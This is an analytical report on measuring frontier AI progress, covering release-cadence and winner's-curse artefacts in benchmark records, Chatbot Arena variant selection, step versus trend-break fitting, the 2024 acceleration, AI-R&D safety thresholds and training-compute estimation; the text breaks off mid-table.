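With one release a year, the public frontier matches the companies' capability on launch day and is 15 points behind just before the next launch, for an average gap of 7.5 points. With a release every two months, the gap reaches only 2.5 points and averages 1.25. In general, the average gap is half the rate of growth multiplied by the time between releases. Switching from yearly releases to one every two months therefore gives the public frontier a one-time gain of 6.25 points on average, even though the companies are improving no faster.

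If underlying capability is 100 at the start of the first year and the schedule changes at the start of the third, a chart of yearly averages shows this:

| Year | Releases in the year | Average public score | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | |
| 2 | 1 | 115 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 136.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 151.25 | 15 |

The third year looks 40% faster than the second, and then the old rate returns. Someone who had data for only the first three years would probably report an acceleration.

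The artefact affects the daily maximum most. In this example, the records and the interpolated values all lie on the true line, so both give 15 points a year before and after the switch. Interpolation removes the distortion completely only if each release is the best its developer could do that day. Companies often hold finished models back for a while, and a change in that delay shifts the points on the chart, which interpolation can't correct.

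Faster releases can explain only a limited part of the record's rise, because the public frontier's lag behind unreleased models can't fall below zero. Records now last about seven weeks, so at 14 points a year the public frontier is about 0.9 points behind on average, and even daily releases could add no more than that. During the year GPT-4 held the record, growth of 6 points a year would have meant an average lag of about 3 points. The faster schedule may therefore account for something like 2 of the 36 points the record has risen since GPT-4. This is a rough estimate, since nobody outside the companies knows what their unreleased models could do in 2023. Release cadence looks like a minor part of the long-run trend, though it can still dominate a comparison between two neighbouring quarters.

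### How long a model stays at the top

In July 2026, Epoch AI measured how long each record on the ECI had lasted. GPT-4 held the record longest, at 352 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 98, o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. The 17 models that led after GPT-4 held the record for a median of about seven weeks.

Short stays at the top don't necessarily mean more competition, because one developer that splits a year's improvement into six launches can produce the same short stays as six rivals. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets them as a sign of much fiercer competition, with smaller jumps arriving more quickly. The jumps are smaller, but in the September table, OpenAI replaced one of its own models in eight of the 17 changes at the top since GPT-4. When the lead is counted by company, OpenAI held it for 216 straight days from the release of o3 in April 2025,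 and for another 180 from December 2025.

Many of the changes are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, and says that some leads would last moderately longer if it required a statistically significant difference. Revisions to the scores can also change the list of leaders. In the July analysis, Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so that edition shows no change of leader on 9 June, whereas the September table does.

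On leaderboards that rank models by users' votes, the lead can change even faster. On November 14, 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena. A new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another experimental Gemini retook first place the next day. A foundation model takes far longer than a week to develop, so these dates show when the two companies chose to release models they already had.

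### Several models on one day

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, 23 April 2026, but their scores in the September table, 158.7 and 161.7, differ by about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. Pro differs mainly in that it is more expensive and designed to use more computation on each answer.

A rate that compares unlike tiers mixes this difference with progress. OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 in two tiers on one day, 11 December 2025, which allows four comparisons over the same 133 days:

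| Model on 11 December 2025 | Model on 23 April 2026 | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (153.3) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (153.3) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | GPT-5.5 (158.7) | 10 |

The first two rows are both sensible comparisons, one of the standard product and the other of the best product OpenAI sold. The last two rows compare different products, but a chart of records can easily include a comparison like the third. When a company first introduces a premium tier, the frontier jumps by the amount the extra computation adds, and later premium models continue from that higher level.

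Tiers also change the number of records. Epoch AI counts only GPT-5.5 Pro as the record of 23 April, although the standard GPT-5.5 also beat the previous record holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, by 0.1 points. The standard versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also beat the records that stood before their launches. If OpenAI had released each of these three standard versions a day before its Pro version, the chart would have three more records, each less than 0.3 points above the previous one, even though the same models would have been on sale by the end of each week.

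### The winner is usually a little lucky

A chart of record scores shows the highest results, which tend to come from models whose measurement error was in their favour. Economists call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that the term comes from auctions of oil leases, where the company that most overestimates an oil field's value tends to win.

The size of the effect follows from the statistics of maxima. If *N* models are equally capable and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best score is too high on average by

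$$\text{bias} = \sigma\, e_N$$

where *e* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten models it is 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1.5 ECI points, the best of ten scores about 2.3 points too high, or two months of progress at 14 points a year.

| Equally capable models | Expected excess of the best score | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
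| 2 | 0.8 points | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 6 weeks |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 2 months |
| 50 | 3.4 points | 3 months |

The bias grows quickly with the first few serious contenders and then more slowly. If the number of contenders stays the same from year to year, every record is too high by a similar amount and the slope is unaffected. An increase from two contenders to ten would add a one-time bias of about 1.5 points, in the same way as a faster release schedule.

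Errors that the models share, such as those from a benchmark whose difficulty the index has misjudged, reduce the bias, because they can't help one model to beat the others. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, only the independent part matters for the choice of winner, and the bias becomes

$$\text{bias} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_N$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the best score of ten is too high by about 1.2 points instead of 2.3. With a correlation of 1, there is no selection bias, but the shared error still moves the whole group's scores up or down. This matters when someone compares the group with older models scored on different tests.

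Some evidence suggests that this applies to the ECI. In the September table, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score within 1.4 points of each other. If the four were equally capable and had independent errors of 1.5 points, their scores would typically span about 3 points. The narrower range is what one would expect if they share much of their error, but with only four models it could also be chance.

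Real differences between models also reduce the bias. Suppose ten models vary in true capability with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and their measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation. On average, the best score will then be about 3.3 points above the group's average capability, with half of that excess due to luck and half due to the top-scoring model being more capable.

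*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens when an automatic procedure tries several configurations of a model and someone reports the winning configuration's score. Across configurations with 11 open models, these scores were consistently too high, and adding a conventional confidence interval showed the uncertainty around the inflated score without correcting it. *SOTA or Luck?* proposes a resampling correction that estimates how much each leaderboard position benefits from noise and allows for errors that models share within a task.

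A running maximum repeats the selection with each new measurement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a simulation of companies, evaluators and customers that advances in monthly rounds. In each round, the program draws a noisy benchmark score for a company, and the company's published score is the higher of the new result and its previous best. The rule is meant to imitate how companies publicly report results.

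The published score can therefore rise even when capability does not. On a test of 500 questions, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If a company tested that model on new questions each month and published only the best result so far, the expected score would be 53.6% after 12 months and almost 55% after 40. Repeated tests on the same questions would vary less, because the choice of questions would not add noise. Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses, and it does not estimate how common this is among developers.

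### Testing variants in private

The clearest evidence that developers choose among several models before they publish comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for rating players from the results of their games. On the scale borrowed from chess, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

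$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

where *S* is a model's score. A lead of 50 points means winning 57% of votes, not counting ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million votes with a sample of anonymous contests collected between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before its Llama 4 launch and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Reka, a small company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many variants, publish the score of one and leave the rest undisclosed. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could later use. If the two differed, the point on the chart belongs to a different model from the release it is named after.

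To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. Testing 20 and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match.) They then tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

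Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025. It also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping intervals. Each score has a margin of about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by submitting twice and keeping the better result.

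The main disagreement is about how much testing many variants raises the best score. Arena's own simulation of identical submissions, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. The formula for the best of *N* helps explain the difference. Arena's result implies random errors of about 5 points per score, while the 50-point gain implies a spread of about 27 points. That spread is far too large to be voting noise after thousands of votes, so it must come mostly from differences in quality between variants, which Singh and colleagues included in their simulation.

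*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that this mixes luck, which is a bias, with finding the variant that users really prefer, which the operators consider part of a benchmark's job. They are right if the reader wants to know how good the published model is. The objection is weaker for comparing companies, because a developer that tried 27 variants will rank above one that tried a single variant even if their research is equally good. Selection among the 27 also favored whatever pleased this site's visitors, and a variant can improve at that without improving at anything else.

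Arena's other defence is that new votes keep arriving, so the lucky votes from the test period make up a shrinking share of the record. If a model wins its place with 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, an initial bias of 11 points falls to about 5 or 6. Arena said that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release. This is a sensible fix for the permanent ranking, but it does less for a chart that records who was first on launch day.

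These votes don't enter the ECI directly, because Epoch AI uses only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1 and leaves out chess-style ratings. But the index does use developers' own reports of scores on fixed sets of questions, and developers can make the same selection before anyone outside the company sees a score. Fixed questions get no equivalent of fresh votes, so if a developer picks the luckiest of ten checkpoints, the advantage stays in the published score until someone tests the chosen model on questions that weren't used to choose it.

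## Did progress speed up, or did one step make it look so?

Suppose the best score on an index rises 6 points a year, gains an extra 5 points in a single month, and then goes back to rising 6 points a year. That one-time jump is a step change. If the score instead starts rising 12 points a year, and the faster rate lasts, that is a trend break. Ten months after the change, the score is 5 points above the old trend in both cases. After five years, it is still 5 points above the old trend with the step change, but 30 points above it with the trend break.

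### How a jump tilts a straight line

A straight line fitted to the whole period turns a step into a faster rate. Least squares sets the slope to the covariance of date and score divided by the variance of the dates. If the scores are spread evenly over *T* years, the variance is *T*²/12. A jump of *J* points in the middle of the period adds *JT*/8 to the covariance, so the slope rises by

$$\frac{JT/8}{T^2/12} = \frac{1.5\,J}{T}$$

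A jump of 5 points halfway through two years therefore adds 3.75 points a year to the fitted slope, so a true rate of 6 points a year becomes 9.75. The jump actually raised the total gain over the two years from 12 points to 17, or 8.5 a year. The fitted line overshoots this average because a straight line can only account for a jump by getting steeper.

| Length of the window | Fitted rate, if the true rate is 6 and a 5-point jump falls in the middle |
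|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.5 points a year |
| 2 years | 9.75 |
| 4 years | 7.9 |

The distortion is smaller when the jump falls near either end of the window. A 5-point jump a tenth of the way through a two-year window adds only 1.35 points a year.

A better formula gives the jump and the change of rate a term each:

$$y = a + bt + s\,\big(J + c\,(t - t_0)\big)$$

Here *y* is the score, *t* is the date, *t*₀ is the date of the change and *b* is the rate of improvement before it. *s* is 0 before *t*₀ and 1 after. *J* is the size of the jump and *c* is the lasting change in the rate, so a pure step has *c* = 0 and a pure trend break has *J* = 0. The first model after a jump is enough for a fair estimate of *J*, but estimating *c* takes several later releases.

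### False alarms in invented data

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their capability scores would reveal an acceleration by simulating data in which capability rises at a steady rate until a chosen date and then at least twice as fast. Each simulated model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. A program then uses only these scores to estimate the models' capabilities, fit a line with one break to the leading models and find the date of the break. It reports an acceleration if the second slope exceeds the first by a set factor.

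With moderate noise, the program found a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

But the program also flagged accelerations in data where the rate was constant. It did so 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose someone checks 100 periods, a real doubling is under way in 10 of them, and the program finds all 10. At the average false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than one in four alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging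 possible accelerations that need further investigation.

The test also didn't include any jumps followed by progress at the old rate. Every invented acceleration was a bend in a continuous line, so the false-alarm figures don't measure how often the program would mistake such a jump for a trend break. That mistake seems likely in practice, because someone watching for an acceleration looks at the newest data, and a line that bends upward near its end fits a recent jump quite well.

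### The break of 2024

In the real scores from 2023 onward, Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in spring 2024. Capability rose 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just short of the doubling needed to count as a detection. When they included about 100 scores from before 2023, the second rate was 1.7 times the first and the break came in mid-2024. Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 and found a change from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warned that values before 2023 are very uncertain.

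In the longer series, Ho and colleagues put GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 at about 1.0 units and GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 at about 0.6, even though many people were less impressed by GPT-5's improvement. They suggest that GPT-5 felt like a smaller advance because so many notable models had come out since GPT-4. Another possibility is that the early scores are wrong.

METR's time horizon gives a similar picture. Epoch AI found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times that depend strongly on where the trend starts:

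| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 |

Suppose horizons had always doubled every 196 days, apart from one extra doubling at the midpoint of 2024–2025. By the formula for a jump, a line fitted to those two years would rise 2.6 doublings a year, a doubling time of about 140 days. A doubling time of 89 days would require a jump of about three doublings, an eightfold increase in task length on top of the normal trend. So an ordinary step doesn't explain the short doubling time. METR's correction of March 2026 lowers recent horizons by at most a third of a doubling.

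### Eight curves and four measures

A broken line is only one of the shapes that progress could take. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate is constant |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own level and rate |
| Broken line | The rate changes once, if the data justify the extra complexity |
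| Log-augmented line | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The total gain grows as a power of elapsed time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Scores head for infinity at a finite date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers almost always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It used expanding-window validation, fitting each curve to the early releases, predicting the later ones, then adding one more release to the early group and repeating. It mainly compared the average size of the errors over the following six months. Epoch AI then dropped single releases or blocks of days to see whether the best curve changed.

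Epoch AI fitted several trends to each of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. On the first three, progress had clearly accelerated relative to a straight line from 2023. The best predictions overall came from fitting reasoning models separately from other models, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

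The validation keeps later scores out of the fit, but the eight curves were chosen with knowledge of what had happened in 2024. A forecaster in June of that year would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, since none had been released. The split's success is good evidence that it describes the period well, but weaker evidence that anyone could have used it to predict the change.

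WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI points out that this test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in the rate of progress could easily have gone undetected.

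### A jump and a steeper line

Epoch AI reports rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. A least-squares fit to the records in its September 2026 table gives 14.2 and 6.4. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the fitted line for reasoning models is at 137.3 and the line for other models is at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points.

If scores had only jumped by 4.7 points and then continued to rise 6.4 points a year, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 148. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The 14-point difference is much larger than the uncertainty in its score, so the index shows a lasting increase in the rate of progress as well as a jump.

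The size of the increase is less certain, because the rate of 6 points a year depends heavily on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scores 126.2. Claude 3 Opus, which eventually took the record from it, scored only 0.3 points higher. Without GPT-4, the line through the remaining non-reasoning records rises 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Reasoning models would then have improved 1.3 times as fast as the others, not 2.2 times. A step followed by growth of 10.8 points a year would have reached 156 by June 2026, which is still 6.5 points too low.

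Leaving GPT-4 out is hard to justify as a general rule, because it really did lead for a long time. But its score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scores only 121.9. If the March version had that score too, the rate for non-reasoning models would be 8.3. The rate of progress increases under all these choices, but it more than doubles under only some of them.

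### Did the change come before reasoning models?

Reasoning models could have caused the break that Ho and colleagues found, even though it comes about five months before o1-mini, because a jump in September could easily appear as a bend in the spring. When the two parts of a broken line have to meet, the line can't show a sudden rise, so its steep part must start early enough to reach the higher level in time. The two lines fitted above cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-mini.

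The non-reasoning models' scores are better evidence for an earlier change. They rose by 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, after hardly rising in the year before, so something began improving these models too before September 2024.

Epoch AI says that its division into reasoning and non-reasoning models is imperfect because several changes happened within a few months. Developers let models use more computation to answer, they relied more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results), and models began to write out long chains of reasoning. A developer could use more reinforcement learning without releasing a reasoning model, so the effects of that training could have begun to appear before o1-mini.

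Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.4 points when given a reasoning budget, close to the 4.7-point jump between the two lines. The jump may therefore come mostly from letting models reason before they answer, but that would not explain why scores then kept rising faster.

### What sorting the models can hide

The two lines cover mostly different years. The non-reasoning records run from March 2023 to February 2025 and the reasoning records from September 2024 to June 2026, an overlap of less than six months. If better data, larger research budgets or anything else sped up the whole field in late 2024, the effect would look like an advantage of reasoning models.

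Once reasoning models did better, companies also had reason to give them the best researchers and the most computation. The line for the other models shows what they achieved as effort began to shift, not what they would have achieved if reasoning models had never worked. The difference between 14 and 6 points a year is therefore a poor estimate of what reasoning itself contributed.

Some models are also hard to assign to either series of records. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a separate version, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November. The July model scores 140.6 in Epoch AI's table, above GPT-4.5's 137.6, but the table counts it in neither series. Adding it to the non-reasoning line raises the rate from 6.4 to 7.0, so this decision matters much less than the treatment of GPT-4.

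### Could both measures share one artefact?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerate in 2024, but critics argue that they may not be independent evidence of faster progress, because both could have accelerated for the same reason. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, and most tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Since the ECI depends on the mix of tests, this shift would favour the newest models just as they became good at such work.

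METR's tasks could produce a similar bend. They combine very short pieces of work with longer projects, and the longer ones may separate models more sharply. If a project requires ten successful steps in a row, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole project from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on the steps then looks like a sudden acceleration when models become good enough to complete the projects. METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so the time horizon could include part of this effect.

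Ho and colleagues tested how much the ECI method's results depend on the choice of benchmarks. They removed benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the trials. But random removal leaves the balance of subjects mostly unchanged, and they tested the average rate of progress, not the change in 2024.

They also compared nine benchmarks on which major developers had published results with ten on which those developers had not. Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at their average rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the idea that developers' favourite tests inflate the index. The comparison can't show whether newer tests differ from older ones, since all 19 dated from 2024 or later.

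The lack of a break in WeirdML V2 fits the critics' account, because that index uses a single set of tasks throughout, but it fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well. Researchers could distinguish between the two by running old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that covers the whole range of difficulty, with the same mix of subjects at every level.

### Faster at what?

Even if the acceleration is real, it may be narrow. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI notes that this makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable signal of success. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to judge.

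This would not make the measured acceleration false. Programs that write better software faster are useful, including to the people who build AI systems. But we can't use a doubled rate of progress on checkable tasks to estimate the rate on work such as negotiating a contract. Nobody has yet published a long enough series of measurements on such work to test for a change in the rate.

### Acceleration as a safety threshold

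Several developers treat faster progress as a sign that they need stronger safeguards. They are concerned that AI systems could speed up AI research, and so produce better systems that speed it up further. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of three companies.

Anthropic's threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and that automated research plausibly account for much of the doubling. OpenAI's highest threshold is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

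If "several months" means three, the first two thresholds require the same amount of extra progress. With a baseline of *r* points a year:

$$\text{Anthropic: } (2r - r) \times 1 = r \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } (5r - r) \times \tfrac{1}{4} = r$$

Either way, the developer gains one extra year of normal progress. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum that all three companies should be able to accept: progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. To test it, they compare a developer's newest leading model with one at least three months older:

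$$\frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}} \;\ge\; 5\,r$$

*C* is a capability score such as the ECI, and *t* is the release date. They tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from a chart in Anthropic's documentation. Mythos scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which is a gain of 43.6 points a year. The baseline was the slope from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. Mythos's rate was 2.7 times the baseline and did not cross the threshold.

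The baseline comes from a fixed period because a moving one could hide a large acceleration. If the rate of progress grew by 50% every year, it would never reach a fivefold threshold measured against the previous year, even though after four years it would be more than five times the first year's rate.

Even with a fixed baseline, the choice of period could decide the result here. The year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes the arrival of reasoning models, and that jump raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to reach. The same gain by Mythos would be 5.4 times the trend, and would cross the threshold, if the baseline were Epoch AI's figure of about 8 points a year before April 2024. This comparison is rough because Anthropic and Epoch AI use different selections of benchmarks.

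The test also can't distinguish a step from a trend break, because it uses only two models. A single jump worth one year of baseline progress satisfies the proposed rule even if the old rate holds before and after it. It would also double that year's progress, which meets the numerical part of Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's requirement that the pace be sustainable sensibly guards against this, but checking it requires more models.

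Anterola and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Companies could delay a release to lengthen the gap between models, so outside auditors may need to see capabilities earlier. The test is also retrospective, because by the time a model shows a fast gain, it is already available to speed up work on the next one. They argue that an increase in the rate of progress might justify further safety measures even if AI did not cause it, since other risks would also arrive sooner.

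### Anthropic's rate in 2026

Staff surveys are a weak substitute for this kind of measurement. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because of its survey's small sample and framing. METR then studied the company from the inside from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models.

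The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement allows a range from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The unreleased models continued to improve at the faster rate, which makes it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single step and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. Someone who looked only at public models could make that argument, as thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Globaia reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

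METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both problems also affect the estimates for 2024. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

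Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold is disputed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report and the policy as showing that it does. But the policy compares the current rate with the rate without significant help from AI, not with the past rate. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the current rate would be only about 1.7 times that. That is less than a doubling, but the policy also covers a doubling that the company expects, and METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months.

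In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate report on where the company stands against its policy. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Before the new report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outside researchers therefore can't refit the line themselves or check how well a single step would explain the unreleased models.

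## How much does training compute say about capability?

After studying Anthropic from the inside, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration. Outside researchers rarely get that kind of access. For most leading models, they have to estimate training compute from the model's size or the computers used to train it, and then judge how much of the model's capability is due to compute.

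### Two ways to estimate training compute

One way is to count operations, starting from a model's parameters, another name for its weights. To process one token, a dense model, which uses all its parameters every time, does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also involves a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

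$$F \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *F* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* must be the number of active parameters. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, lists Kimi K2 as having 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which works out to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 6. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, the multiplier is typically between 5 and 8. The estimate for Kimi K2 could therefore be between 2.3 and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

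The short formula is less accurate for small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* adds up the operations in each layer of the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ because about 30% of that model's parameters are in lookup tables, which require no multiplication.

The other way starts from the hardware:

$$F = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

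Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. OpenAI reported that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. That comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 13.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at 50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

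Developers know their own utilisation, so the hardware method suits them better. The European Union's guidelines for general-purpose AI include it, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on the Thomson 1 models, uses it to list the compute of each training stage.

### How Epoch AI marks uncertain values

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,200 systems, the oldest from 1950. Its staff enter the developer's own figure for training compute where one exists, and otherwise estimate it and note their method. They count 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Two training runs with the same FLOP count may therefore have taken different amounts of chip time.

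Each record has one of three confidence labels, which Epoch AI defines by how far off the value could be:

| Label | 90% range | Range around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 either way | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | a factor of 10 either way | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | a factor of about 30 either way | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI can still label a training-compute estimate Confident if only the utilisation figure is missing. MedBERT, a medical language model, gets a lower label because its developers didn't say which number format they used, which could change the estimate fourfold. The estimate for GPT-4 is labelled Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch AI's graphs mark such estimates with a small question mark.

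These ranges are wide even compared with the growth in training compute. The compute used to train the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, so a factor of 30 in either direction equals about two years of growth.

If a model's size, data and hardware are all unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the new model's scores. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks depend on compute. Including them would partly reproduce the curve used to make them.

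### Why compute became a proxy for capability

Benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, which a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model. Epoch AI gives this link as one reason lawmakers use compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act, to identify models of interest.

The link is clearest among models that differ in size but share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and the same kind of data. Ho and colleagues describe it with a straight line:

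$$C = k \log F + b$$

*C* is the capability score on the original scale, and the logarithm is natural. The slope *k* determines how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. The average *k* was 0.168 across the three families of Meta's Llama models with enough data, each containing four models. At that slope, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units to *C*, or about 9 ECI points.

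Training compute stops tracking capability when *b* changes. A model with a better training recipe can match an older model's score using less compute, or score higher using the same amount.

### From the line to a yearly rate

Algorithmic efficiency is usually expressed as the reduction in compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Suppose an old model and a new one have the same capability:

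$$k \log F_{\text{old}} + b_{\text{old}} = k \log F_{\text{new}} + b_{\text{new}}$$

Rearranging gives the ratio of their compute:

$$\frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}} = \exp\left(\frac{b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}}{k}\right)$$

Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing by 0.168 gives 1.77, and the exponential of 1.77 is about 5.9, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.9 × 10²³ after two years.

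The central estimate depends heavily on which Llama family supplies the slope:

| Family | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
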